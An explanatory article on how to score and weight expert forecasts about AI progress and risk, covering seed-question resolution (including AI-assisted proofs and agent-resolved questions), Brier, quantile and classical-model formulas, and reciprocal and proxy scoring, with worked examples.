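On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organizations behind the proof-checking software Lean endorsed it the next day.

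If the panel's organizers counted this as a "yes" and scored the 2040 forecasts now, an expert who gave 81% would receive 0.04, the median forecast would receive 0.16, and an expert who gave 30% would receive 0.49. Some of the experts who gave high probabilities may have understood AI's progress in mathematics better than their colleagues. But others may give high probabilities to every question about AI, and the questions that would show this could stay open for another 14 years.

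The question can resolve "yes" only with credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that either AI or people who acknowledge substantial help from AI have found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, a majority of five mathematicians from the relevant field would also have to vote that the AI's contribution was original and important and probably could not have come about without the AI. Without credible reports, the question resolves "no".

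The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the announcement on December 4, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will not award the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the prize rules also require publication in an approved outlet and at least two years of scrutiny. An award therefore could not come before late 2028.

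The panel's question does not mention an award. Read literally, it requires only that the Clay Mathematics Institute state that someone has found a solution and that the five mathematicians then agree about the AI's part. If the organizers waited for the prize decision instead, they might have to resolve the 2027 question "no" more than a year after the proof appeared. The rules don't give a deadline for the report, so the organizers could also leave that question open and resolve it later.

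The choice affects the scores. Suppose one expert gave 5% for 2027 and another gave 25%. If the question resolves "yes", their Brier scores are 0.90 and 0.56, and the second expert wins because lower scores are better. If it resolves "no", their scores are 0.0025 and 0.06, and the first expert wins.

Like the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem is a candidate. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Scientific American considers the prize problem solved as written, but notes that some mathematicians may call the external force a loophole. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, so the panel's organizers can't count on a prize decision to settle that case either.

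Analysts can remove early-resolution bias by scoring only at dates fixed in advance and including only questions whose deadlines have passed. A 2040 question that resolves "yes" early is then not scored until 2040, when those that resolve "no" can be scored too. Asking for one quantity at several dates also helps here, because the analyst can score the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 as those deadlines pass. Questions such as "What will the top score be on January 1, 2028?" largely avoid the problem, because they normally resolve on the stated date whether progress is fast or slow.

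### Automating the work

Language models can now write and resolve forecasting questions in large numbers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts as starting points. The agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents then judged whether each question was worth asking, unambiguous, and resolvable by an AI agent. Filtering the questions and removing duplicates left 1,499, all about events between October and December 2025.

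In January 2026, three agents resolved each question independently, and a fourth agent, running on a different model, decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. An expert forecaster then checked a random sample of 100 questions and found four errors. Two answers had "yes" and "no" reversed, and the system had answered two questions that it should have annulled. From this sample, the researchers estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

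They also estimate that about 3.9% of the questions needed annulment, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. That is a good result for the drafting agents. The resolving agents did poorly at noticing flawed questions, annulling only five of the 1,499 when the estimated rate implies about 58.

An error rate near 5% in resolving questions matters little when comparing AI forecasters on more than a thousand questions, but in a panel with twenty seed questions, the chance of at least one wrong resolution would be about 63%. One wrong resolution can also greatly distort an expert's score. An expert who gave a 5% chance to an event that did not happen would receive a Brier score of 0.90 instead of 0.0025 if the question were resolved as though it had.

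The error rates may also differ for questions about AI. The test set contained only yes-or-no questions, mostly about politics, economics, law and other current affairs. The agents had trouble with databases that require filling in a search form, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDF documents. Analysts can encounter all of these when looking up benchmark results or company safety reports. The agents also struggled to confirm that an obscure event had not happened, because a lack of news coverage proved little. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

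For an expert panel, AI agents are most useful for drafting questions and checking them for ambiguities. In Bosse and colleagues' work, a person with AI assistance took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question carefully, so one person could resolve twenty seed questions in less than five hours.

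## Turning resolved forecasts into weights

Once a seed question resolves, the analyst can score each expert's answer and use the scores to weight the experts. The formula depends on whether the experts gave a probability or a set of percentiles.

### Scoring single questions

For yes-or-no questions, the usual choice is again the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the expert's probability for "yes", and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The analyst averages the scores over all the questions. Some researchers add the squared error for "no" to the one for "yes", so their scores run from 0 to 2, as in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024).

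A little algebra shows why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If an expert believes that the probability is q but reports p, the expert's expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expert has no control over the last term. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so the expert expects the best score from an honest answer. The last term also makes the expected score worse on some questions than on others. Someone who knows that an event has a 50% chance still expects a score of 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance.

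The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome, is also proper. But an expert who gave 0% to something that then happened would score minus infinity, and no later success could make up for it. The Brier score is safer for a panel with ten or twenty questions because its worst possible value is 1, whereas one typing error could determine an expert's weight under the logarithmic score.

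For numerical questions, the analyst can use a quantile score. Let v be the value that the expert gave for a percentile, t the level of that percentile (0.05, 0.50 or 0.95), and x the true value:

Quantile score = t(x − v) if x is at or above v, and (1 − t)(v − x) if x is below v

Suppose an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a benchmark score are 60, 75 and 90. If the true score is 80, the three penalties are 1.0, 2.5 and 0.5, for a total of 4. If the true score is 95, they are 1.75, 10 and 4.75, for a total of 16.5. This rule also gives experts an incentive to report their true beliefs. Raising the 95th percentile by one point adds 0.05 to the penalty if the true value lies below it and subtracts 0.95 if the true value lies above it. The expected increase and decrease are equal when the expert believes the chance of a higher value is 5%.

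Quantile scores are in the units of the question, so an error in dollars of revenue would far outweigh an error in benchmark points. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which evaluates AI forecasters, divides a closely related score by the size of the true answer to make questions comparable.

### Difficulty, baselines and luck

An expert's average score depends heavily on which questions they answered. In a test of seven language models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to differences between questions and 0.5% to differences between models. Human experts may differ from one another more than those models do, but the problem is the same. Suppose one expert averages 0.20 on questions where the panel averages 0.25, and another averages 0.05 on questions where the panel averages 0.04. The second expert has the better raw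 score, but only the first did better than the panel.

The simplest correction is to subtract a measure of each question's difficulty. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the median of recent forecasts by other people. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, has used an adjusted score that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives as:

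Adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions

If every expert answers every question, this subtracts the same amount from everyone and leaves the ranking alone. It matters when answers are missing.

Even with complete answers, uncertain questions can dominate the average score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips scores about 0.125. A forecaster with no special insight into the rare events who scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin flips averages about 0.10, a better score because lower is better. This ranking is a poor result for a study of rare catastrophes. The analyst can report the two kinds of question separately, or rescale the scores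 so that they vary equally across experts on every question.

To compare an expert with a simple baseline forecast, such as a straight trend line, the analyst can compute a skill score:

Skill = 1 − (expert's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

A positive number means that the expert beat the baseline. Suppose a benchmark's top score is 60 and has been rising by two points a month. For a year from now, a no-change forecast is 60 and a trend forecast is 84. If the true score turns out to be 80 and the expert's median was 75, the expert missed by 5 points, the no-change forecast by 20 and the trend forecast by 4. The expert's skill is therefore 0.75 against no change but −0.25 against the trend. Because the result depends on the baseline, an analyst should choose the baselines in advance, and could also add each one to the panel as an extra member that can receive weight. The Existential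 Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a practical test of how forecasters compare with such baselines.

Some gaps between experts' scores are due to luck. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by d, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions is at most d/√N. If d is 0.1, the gap must exceed 0.02 over 100 questions, or about 0.045 over 20 seed questions, before luck becomes an implausible explanation. For comparison, the paper's author won one forecasting tournament by 0.002.

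No standard formula turns Brier scores into weights. Making weights inversely proportional to the scores would give 55% to an expert who scored 0.10 and 45% to one who scored 0.12. Another option is to average only the best-scoring experts, weighting them equally. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, by Huang, Broomell and Golman, describes this method as having worked well in practice. For a panel with few yes-or-no questions, this avoids treating small gaps in scores as precise measurements.

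### The classical model's formulas

Colson and Cooke object to adding up scores question by question. An expert who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss gets the same total after 100 heads in a row as after 50 heads and 50 tails. The objection is weaker when comparing experts, since anyone who had expected mostly heads would have scored far better in the first case. But it explains why analysts using the classical model score the whole set of answers at once.

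An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals. If the expert's judgments are sound, the expected shares of true values in these intervals are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst compares them with s, the shares observed among the N questions that have resolved:

I(s; p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

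This quantity is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. An interval that contains no true values adds nothing to the sum. The expert's statistical accuracy is then:

Accuracy = P(X ≥ 2N·I(s; p))

X is a random variable that follows the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of shares because the four shares must add up to one. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N·I(s; p) roughly follows this distribution too. The score is therefore the chance that an expert whose probabilities are right would do at least this badly.

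The information score compares the expert's distribution with a uniform one. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains the true value and all the experts' percentiles, and by default extends it by 10% at both ends. If this range has width R, and the expert's four intervals have widths w₁ to w₄ within it, the information for that question is:

p₁ ln(p₁R/w₁) + p₂ ln(p₂R/w₂) + p₃ ln(p₃R/w₃) + p₄ ln(p₄R/w₄)

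The analyst averages this score over the seed questions. On a question with a range from 35 to 95, for example, an expert who gives percentile values of 60, 75 and 90 scores 0.40, and one who gives 67.5, 75 and 82.5 scores 0.96. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses logarithms of the values instead.

The weight is the product of the two scores, subject to a cut-off α:

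Weight = accuracy × information if accuracy is at least α, and 0 otherwise

Dividing each weight by the panel's total turns it into a share. The cut-off discourages experts from reporting percentiles they don't believe, because experts who did so would expect their accuracy to fall below it over a long series of questions. *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2016) proves this only for the long run, so with ten seeds the incentive is approximate.

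### How weights move as answers arrive

In this example, two experts, A and B, have equal information scores, so only accuracy affects their relative weights. Ten seed questions resolve over a year or two. The counts in the table show how many true values fell in each of an expert's four intervals, from below the 5th percentile to above the 95th. The last column applies the weights to a target question about annual losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks. A gives a 10% chance that losses will exceed some critical level, and B gives 40%.

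| Answers so far | A's counts | B's counts | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Weights (A / B) | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | 50% / 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 64% / 36% | 21% |
| 7 | 0, 3, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 3, 2 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 79% / 21% | 16% |
| 10 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 0.83 | 0.006 | 99.3% / 0.7% | 10% |

For B's final score, the sum is:

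I(s; p) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) = −0.1622 − 0.0471 + 0.8318 = 0.6225

Multiplying the sum by 2N, which is 20, gives 12.45. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 12.45 with probability 0.006. For A, the sum is 0.0444, the product is 0.89, and the probability of exceeding it is 0.83.

In each row, A's counts are as close to the expected shares as whole numbers allow. A's accuracy score still varies between 0.68 and 0.84, so differences of that size mean little. Three more answers, two of them above B's 95th percentile, lower B's score from 0.18 to 0.006, and any cut-off above 0.006 would then remove B.

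Early weights are therefore provisional. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, performance weights did not consistently favor the more accurate experts until the analysts used more than 70% of the seeds. Even a nearly complete set can leave the weights unstable. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) recalculated the weights in an ice sheet study for every possible set of 13 of its 16 seeds. Eight of the twenty experts received weight from at least one set, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the set.

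The analyst should take a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, not their percentiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities in the combined answer.

### When one surprise moves many answers

Suppose B's four high misses all came from benchmarks on which a single new model did far better than B expected. The accuracy formula then counts one surprise four times. An expert with sound percentiles would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing four or more true values above the 95th percentile if the ten questions were independent, but about a one-in-twenty chance if four of the questions always moved together.

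Cooke defends independence as something the user of the forecasts wants, not as a claim about what experts believe. The user wants experts who don't need to see the first few answers to learn that their ranges are too narrow. This is reasonable for unrelated facts about the past, but forecasts about AI often resolve in the same few months and are affected by the same model releases and supply of chips, so their outcomes aren't independent even if the expert is sound.

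One remedy is to group questions that a single development could move, and to count each group once. B's counts then become 0, 2, 4, 1, and B's accuracy rises from 0.006 to 0.53. The analyst has to group A's questions the same way. Suppose the same four true values lay between A's median and 95th percentile. A's counts become 1, 4, 1, 1 and A's accuracy falls to 0.28, so B now gets 65% of the weight. A had expected faster progress on every question. That was right for the four benchmarks that the new model affected, but too high for five of the other six questions.

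A milder correction keeps the observed shares but lowers N. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* describes this type of adjustment for comparing data sets of different sizes, and says that several outcomes of one assessment may count as a single seed. With N reduced from ten to seven, A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.03, which gives A 96% of the weight. Because the choice of correction can reverse the ranking, the analyst should fix both the groups and the rule before any answers arrive.

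Spreading resolution dates over several years also helps, because a surprise in one year may not recur in the next. However, an earlier surprise still affects the answers to later questions about levels. If a new model raises a benchmark's top score by 20 points in 2027, the 2028 score will include those points too. Questions about how much the score will rise during 2028 are less affected by the 2027 jump, although a higher score leaves less room for further gains.

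The analyst can also shrink the weights toward equality:

Adjusted weight = (1 − c) × performance weight + c/n

Here n is the number of experts, and c runs from 0, which keeps the performance weights, to 1, which makes all weights equal. With c at 0.5, the final weights in the example become 75% and 25%. In *Shrinking the Variance in Experts' "Classical" Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023) developed a version that shrinks each expert's weight by a different amount. They estimate how much each weight would vary with a new set of seed questions, and pull the least stable weights furthest toward a panel average.

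The researchers' tests of this method on two old studies with unusually many seeds were inconclusive. On the held-out questions, the combined forecast's accuracy went from 0.750 to 0.759 in one study and from 0.015 to 0.004 in the other. In 49 newer studies, shrunken weights based on samples of seven seeds mostly performed about as well as ordinary weights based on the full sets, but there were too few seeds to hold any out for that test. If all the seeds share one time window, every sample contains the same shock, so the weights look more stable than they are. Shrinking the weights by a fixed amount that the analyst chooses in advance is cruder but does not depend on an estimate of their stability.

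### Evidence that performance weights help

Colson and Cooke cross-validated performance weights by setting them with 80% of each study's seeds and comparing them with equal weights on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which a study with ten seeds has 45. Performance weights scored higher on accuracy times information in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42. If neither method were better, the chance of performance weights scoring higher in at least 42 would be about two in ten million.

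The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, average accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. In the earlier 33 studies, performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. The size of the gain depends on whether at least one expert is good. When the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, performance weights scored on average 2.1 times as high as equal weights, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies.

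For a single best estimate, weighting adds much less. On 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians had errors 1.65 times as large as those of the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as those of the median of the equally weighted one. Most of the improvement came from combining full distributions, and the weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. Hanea and Nane likewise report that equal weights often do well for central estimates, while performance weights are better for describing uncertainty.

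Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen removed one seed at a time, and performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng also removed one seed at a time in two larger analyses. Performance weights did significantly better in the first, but there was no significant difference in the second.

Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. If weights depend on how well each forecast fits the tosses, both experts get equal weight, and the combined chance of tails is 50%. Removing one tail to use as the test makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, so the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%.

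The differences between experts could also be noise, for example because some were tired or unlucky with the questions. To check this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the panel members, a thousand times per study. If the differences were noise, the real panels should have looked like the scrambled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels, whereas chance would produce two or three such cases. They still estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. Their results support weighting as a general method, but a particular panel's weights may be wrong.

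### Testing the weights on later answers

All of these tests score experts on seeds answered in a single study, so they can't show whether weights from one period work in the next. Prospective seeds make that test possible because they resolve at different times. A panel that meets in December 2026 could forecast thirty questions, with fifteen resolving by the end of 2027 and the other fifteen by the end of 2028. The analyst would compute and publish weights after the first fifteen resolve, then compare the weighted and equally weighted forecasts on the other fifteen. Nobody could adjust the weights to suit the test, because its outcomes would not exist yet. The coin example's bias would not arise either, because the analyst would not be removing answers from a fixed pool.

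Two weaknesses would remain. A breakthrough in 2027 could affect both sets of questions, so an expert who benefited from it in the first set might benefit again in the second. The experts would also have made all thirty forecasts at the same meeting, when some may have been tired or hurried. The panel can fix both problems by meeting again in December 2027 and answering new questions after everyone has seen the 2027 results.

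One panel would still provide only one comparison between performance weights and equal weights. The existing evidence comes from 49 panels, and equal weights did better in seven of them. Organizers of AI panels could build similar evidence by publishing every forecast, resolution and set of weights so that other researchers can pool the results.

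## What to do before the answers arrive

Suppose an expert panel meets, and three months later a regulator has to decide whether to require a safeguard against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The panel's seed questions resolve nine months after it meets, so at the time of the decision the analyst has every expert's forecasts but can't yet score them.

The regulator could postpone the decision until month nine. Otherwise, the analyst could publish an equally weighted answer now and revise it later, or give the panel some retrospective seeds as well, so that a few scores are available from the start. The analyst could also replace the missing scores with something else, such as the experts' records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

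### When waiting is worth it

Waiting for weights can help only if the weights could change the decision. A weighted average of probabilities always lies between the lowest and highest experts' forecasts, so if every forecast falls on the same side of the regulator's threshold for acting, no set of weights can change the decision. The analyst can check this on the day of the elicitation.

Suppose the safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent an attack that would cost $100 million. The regulator should require it if the probability of an attack is above 20%. Expert A puts the probability of an attack after month nine at 10%, and expert B at 40%. Weighting the experts equally gives 25%, so a regulator who decides in month three will require the safeguard.

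Now suppose that the seed questions are equally likely to put nearly all the weight on A or on B, and that the expert they favor is right. A regulator who waited will skip the safeguard and expect to lose $10 million if they favor A, or pay the $20 million if they favor B. The average is $15 million, so waiting saves $5 million, minus the expected damage from attacks between months three and nine.

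If the seeds favor one expert by luck, the probability of an attack is still 25% whichever expert gets the weight, and the average cost of waiting rises to $22.5 million, which is worse than acting at once. With only ten or so seeds, such luck is a real possibility.

The value of waiting also depends on whether the regulator can reverse the decision. If the regulator can require the safeguard in month three and cancel it in month nine after spending $4 million, the expected cost is $17 million, and the safeguard is in place in the meantime. Waiting is then better only if the expected damage during those six months is below $2 million. Some decisions about AI are easy to reverse, such as a rule that companies must report incidents. Postponing is most useful for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as letting the public download a model, because the company cannot get the copies back.

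Sarma and colleagues warn that uncertainty about advanced AI may not resolve before governments have to make important decisions. They recommend plans with explicit, observable triggers for reassessment. A revised forecast can also be a trigger. In the example, the regulator could require the safeguard in month three and announce that it will reconsider if the weighted probability in month nine is below 20%.

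### Publishing a provisional answer

Equal weights are a reasonable start when the decision can't wait. In past studies, performance weights mostly narrowed the ranges and improved the best estimate less, so a regulator who needs only a best estimate loses little by using equal weights. The analyst should also publish how far the answer could move, which in the example is from 25% to anywhere between 10% and 40%. The analyst should publish the date and formula of the revision from the start, because otherwise people who dislike the new answer will suspect that the analyst chose the weights to produce it.

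If the panel also answers retrospective seeds, the analyst can publish weights by month three. But in month nine each expert will also have forecast scores, which may disagree with the retrospective ones. For example, an expert might get an accuracy score of 0.83 on ten retrospective questions but only 0.006 on ten forecasts, because change was faster than the expert expected and four true values landed above the expert's 95th percentile.

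This expert judges the past well but underestimates change, and the pooled score of 0.025 for all twenty answers doesn't show that difference. The forecasts are the better guide for a target question about the future, so the analyst could plan to drop the retrospective seeds once a set number of forecasts have resolved, and announce that number in advance.

### The 2018 conference survey

An early survey of AI researchers had the same gap between answers and scores. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) approached randomly selected attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. ICML and IJCAI, both in Stockholm, covered AI research broadly, while HLAI, in Prague, was about human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses.

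In the target questions, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people were then paid to do. For each level, they gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. At the two higher levels, they answered once for many specialized systems taken together and once for a single broadly capable system, which made five scenarios in all. For specialized systems, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50.

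Four calibration questions asked for the probability of AI milestones that could plausibly occur within three years:

- whether level-four self-driving cars, which need no human driver under certain conditions, would be available by the end of 2019
- whether level-five cars, which need no driver under any conditions, would be available by the end of 2021
- a question about the quality of milestones from the AI company DeepMind
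- in Stockholm, whether OpenAI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and in Prague, whether anyone would use deepfakes to affect the coming US elections

Some of these questions were still open when the researchers analyzed the survey, so they tried a shortcut they called naive calibration. They reasoned that nobody without inside information can be certain about the future, so they flagged everyone who answered 0% or 100% to at least one of the four questions. That group included 41 of the 157 experts who remained after the researchers removed seven respondents in jobs such as sales and journalism.

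They then tested whether flagged experts answered the target questions differently, controlling for occupation, region, conference and gender. Median forecasts did not differ significantly in any of the five scenarios. Uncertainty, measured as the gap between an expert's 10% and 90% dates, differed significantly in the two scenarios at the 99% level. One group's gap was about 1.7 times as wide as the other's for specialized systems and about 1.8 times as wide for a single broad system.

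The researchers do not state which group had the wider gaps. Narrower gaps among the flagged experts would suggest that they were overconfident in general, while wider gaps would suggest that the flag had picked up something else.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues called the results inconclusive and recommended a more carefully designed experiment. That verdict seems right, since they ran ten tests and the two significant results concern nearly the same question. The choice of conference had a clearer effect. Even with the flag in the model, HLAI attendees gave significantly earlier dates in four of the five scenarios.

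The 2019 paper contains no scores for the four calibration questions. The last stated deadline was the end of 2021, so anyone with the original answers could now score at least the questions about cars. But the classical model needs at least ten questions, and one of these four differed between the conferences.

The flag is also a poor substitute for a score. An expert who gives 0% to an event that does not happen gets a perfect Brier score, while a more cautious expert who gives 10% gets 0.01. Some of the 41 may have rounded down from half a percent. When an expert gives 0%, an analyst would do better to ask whether they really mean "impossible" than to reduce their weight. Asking takes a minute on the day of the elicitation.

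### Scoring experts on how well they predict each other

Specialists asked about research on AI forecasting for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) put how to validate forecasts that have only partly resolved among the highest priorities.

One approach is to score experts against each other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with good track records into two groups that cannot communicate. Everyone answers the same question, and each forecaster's penalty depends on the other group:

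Penalty = (forecast − median forecast of the other group)²

A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed should expect its median to be close to the truth, so the forecaster's best answer is their own honest estimate. Since the score does not depend on the actual outcome, organizers can pay prizes immediately, even for a question about 2100.

The weakness is that people can agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. If all three expect the others to say zero, none of them gains by doing the work. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the careful modeling, and everyone who does it expects to reach the same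 answer, the other two can win only by doing it too.

Private information causes a different problem, because a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't will score better by ignoring it. The researchers' remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That works for an obscure article, but not for an AI company's unreleased test results, which an employee on one side may have seen and nobody on the other side can look up.

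To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited people online in June 2021 and asked them to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned the 1,284 participants in the final sample to three groups. One group competed for accuracy prizes, as in an ordinary tournament. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers chose prizewinners by lottery.

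The main measure was the error of each person's median forecast. Participants with reciprocal scoring did about as well as those with accuracy prizes (p = 0.40), and both groups clearly beat the control group. On a second measure, which used all five percentiles each participant gave, the accuracy-prize group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03).

This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the participants were predicting a more skilled panel, which gave them a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting equals would have. An AI panel split into two similar halves would lack that advantage. The comparison was also between groups, whereas an analyst who wants to weight individuals needs to know whether those with the best reciprocal scores are also the most accurate.

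In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Nobody can observe the true effects, because each policy either happened or didn't. The teams ranked the policies' effects in 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But agreement didn't guarantee accuracy on a related question that did have an answer. The forecasters' combined median for total COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. In a survey afterward, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only about 15% on average.

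### Predicting other people's views in the 2022 tournament

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue for using reciprocal scoring on long-range risks, where ordinary scores are unavailable. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a version of this method. Subject experts and superforecasters gave their own probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by 2100, and they also predicted what other participants would say. Unlike the original method, asking for the two separately lets people state an unusual belief and still score well for knowing that others don't share it.

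According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants could earn bonuses if they both predicted others' forecasts well and wrote persuasive explanations. The institute is testing these two skills as early indicators of whose long-range forecasts are reliable. It found that participants better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

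Weights based on these scores would therefore have lowered the combined estimates. That may be appropriate if people who misjudge their colleagues' views also misjudge the evidence about AI. But the same pattern would appear if everyone assumed that others think somewhat as they do. Suppose a panel's median probability of extinction is 2%, and each person guesses a number halfway between that median and their own estimate. Someone who believes 0.5% will guess 1.25% and miss by 0.75 percentage points, while someone who believes 20% will guess 11% and miss by 9. When the median is close to zero, nobody can be far below it, so all the large errors come from people with high estimates, who would score badly even if they were right about the risk.

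Proxy scoring is simpler still because it requires no extra questions. The analyst compares each expert's forecast with the crowd's combined forecast. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) presents this as a way to evaluate forecasters while questions are still open. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an article in the newsletter Telling the Future, reports that these scores have been almost as good at evaluating forecasters as scores based on real outcomes. This makes sense when individual errors cancel out and leave the combined forecast close to the truth.

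When the whole crowd is wrong in the same direction, proxy scores favor forecasts near the consensus over more accurate ones. Suppose a panel's median forecast for a benchmark's top score is 60, one expert says 80, and the score reaches 85. That expert has the worst proxy score before the answer arrives and the best real score afterward. This is plausible, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks.

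For an AI panel, reciprocal scoring looks more useful as an incentive than as a way to weight forecasts. It gives experts a reason to work hard on a question about 2100, and their predictions of one another's forecasts can reveal misunderstandings worth discussing. Giving less weight to experts who disagree with the panel is much harder to justify when the study needs to settle that disagreement.

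### Track records and ability tests

Scores from earlier forecasts don't have this problem, because they compare people's forecasts with what happened. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) write in *The Wisdom of Many in Few* that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy. An analyst who recruits experts with long forecasting records can weight their answers from the first day.

Few AI experts have such a record. According to an estimate in the newsletter article, it takes about 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and the tournament that first identified superforecasters took nine months to do so. A record on other subjects may also be a weaker guide to accuracy on AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had no clear advantage over subject experts on the questions that had resolved.

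Ability tests take much less time. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people about 103 minutes of reasoning and number tests, and asked them to forecast 15 quantities in areas such as economics, politics and entertainment. People who did better on the tests tended to make smaller forecasting errors (correlation −0.71). In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 forecasting questions, the correlation was about −0.67.

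Much shorter versions also worked. Scores on a selection of tests that took about 17 minutes had a correlation of −0.61 with forecasting errors in the first study. One of the most informative tests measured denominator neglect, the tendency to see 9 in 100 as more than 1 in 10 because nine is bigger than one.

Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, report that a related one-hour test, which also includes real forecasting questions, explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. A correlation of 0.67 would explain about 45%. The top fifth of test takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. The forecasting questions in an earlier version took a month or more to resolve, so the full score would not be ready on the first day, but in the example it could still arrive before the decision in month three.

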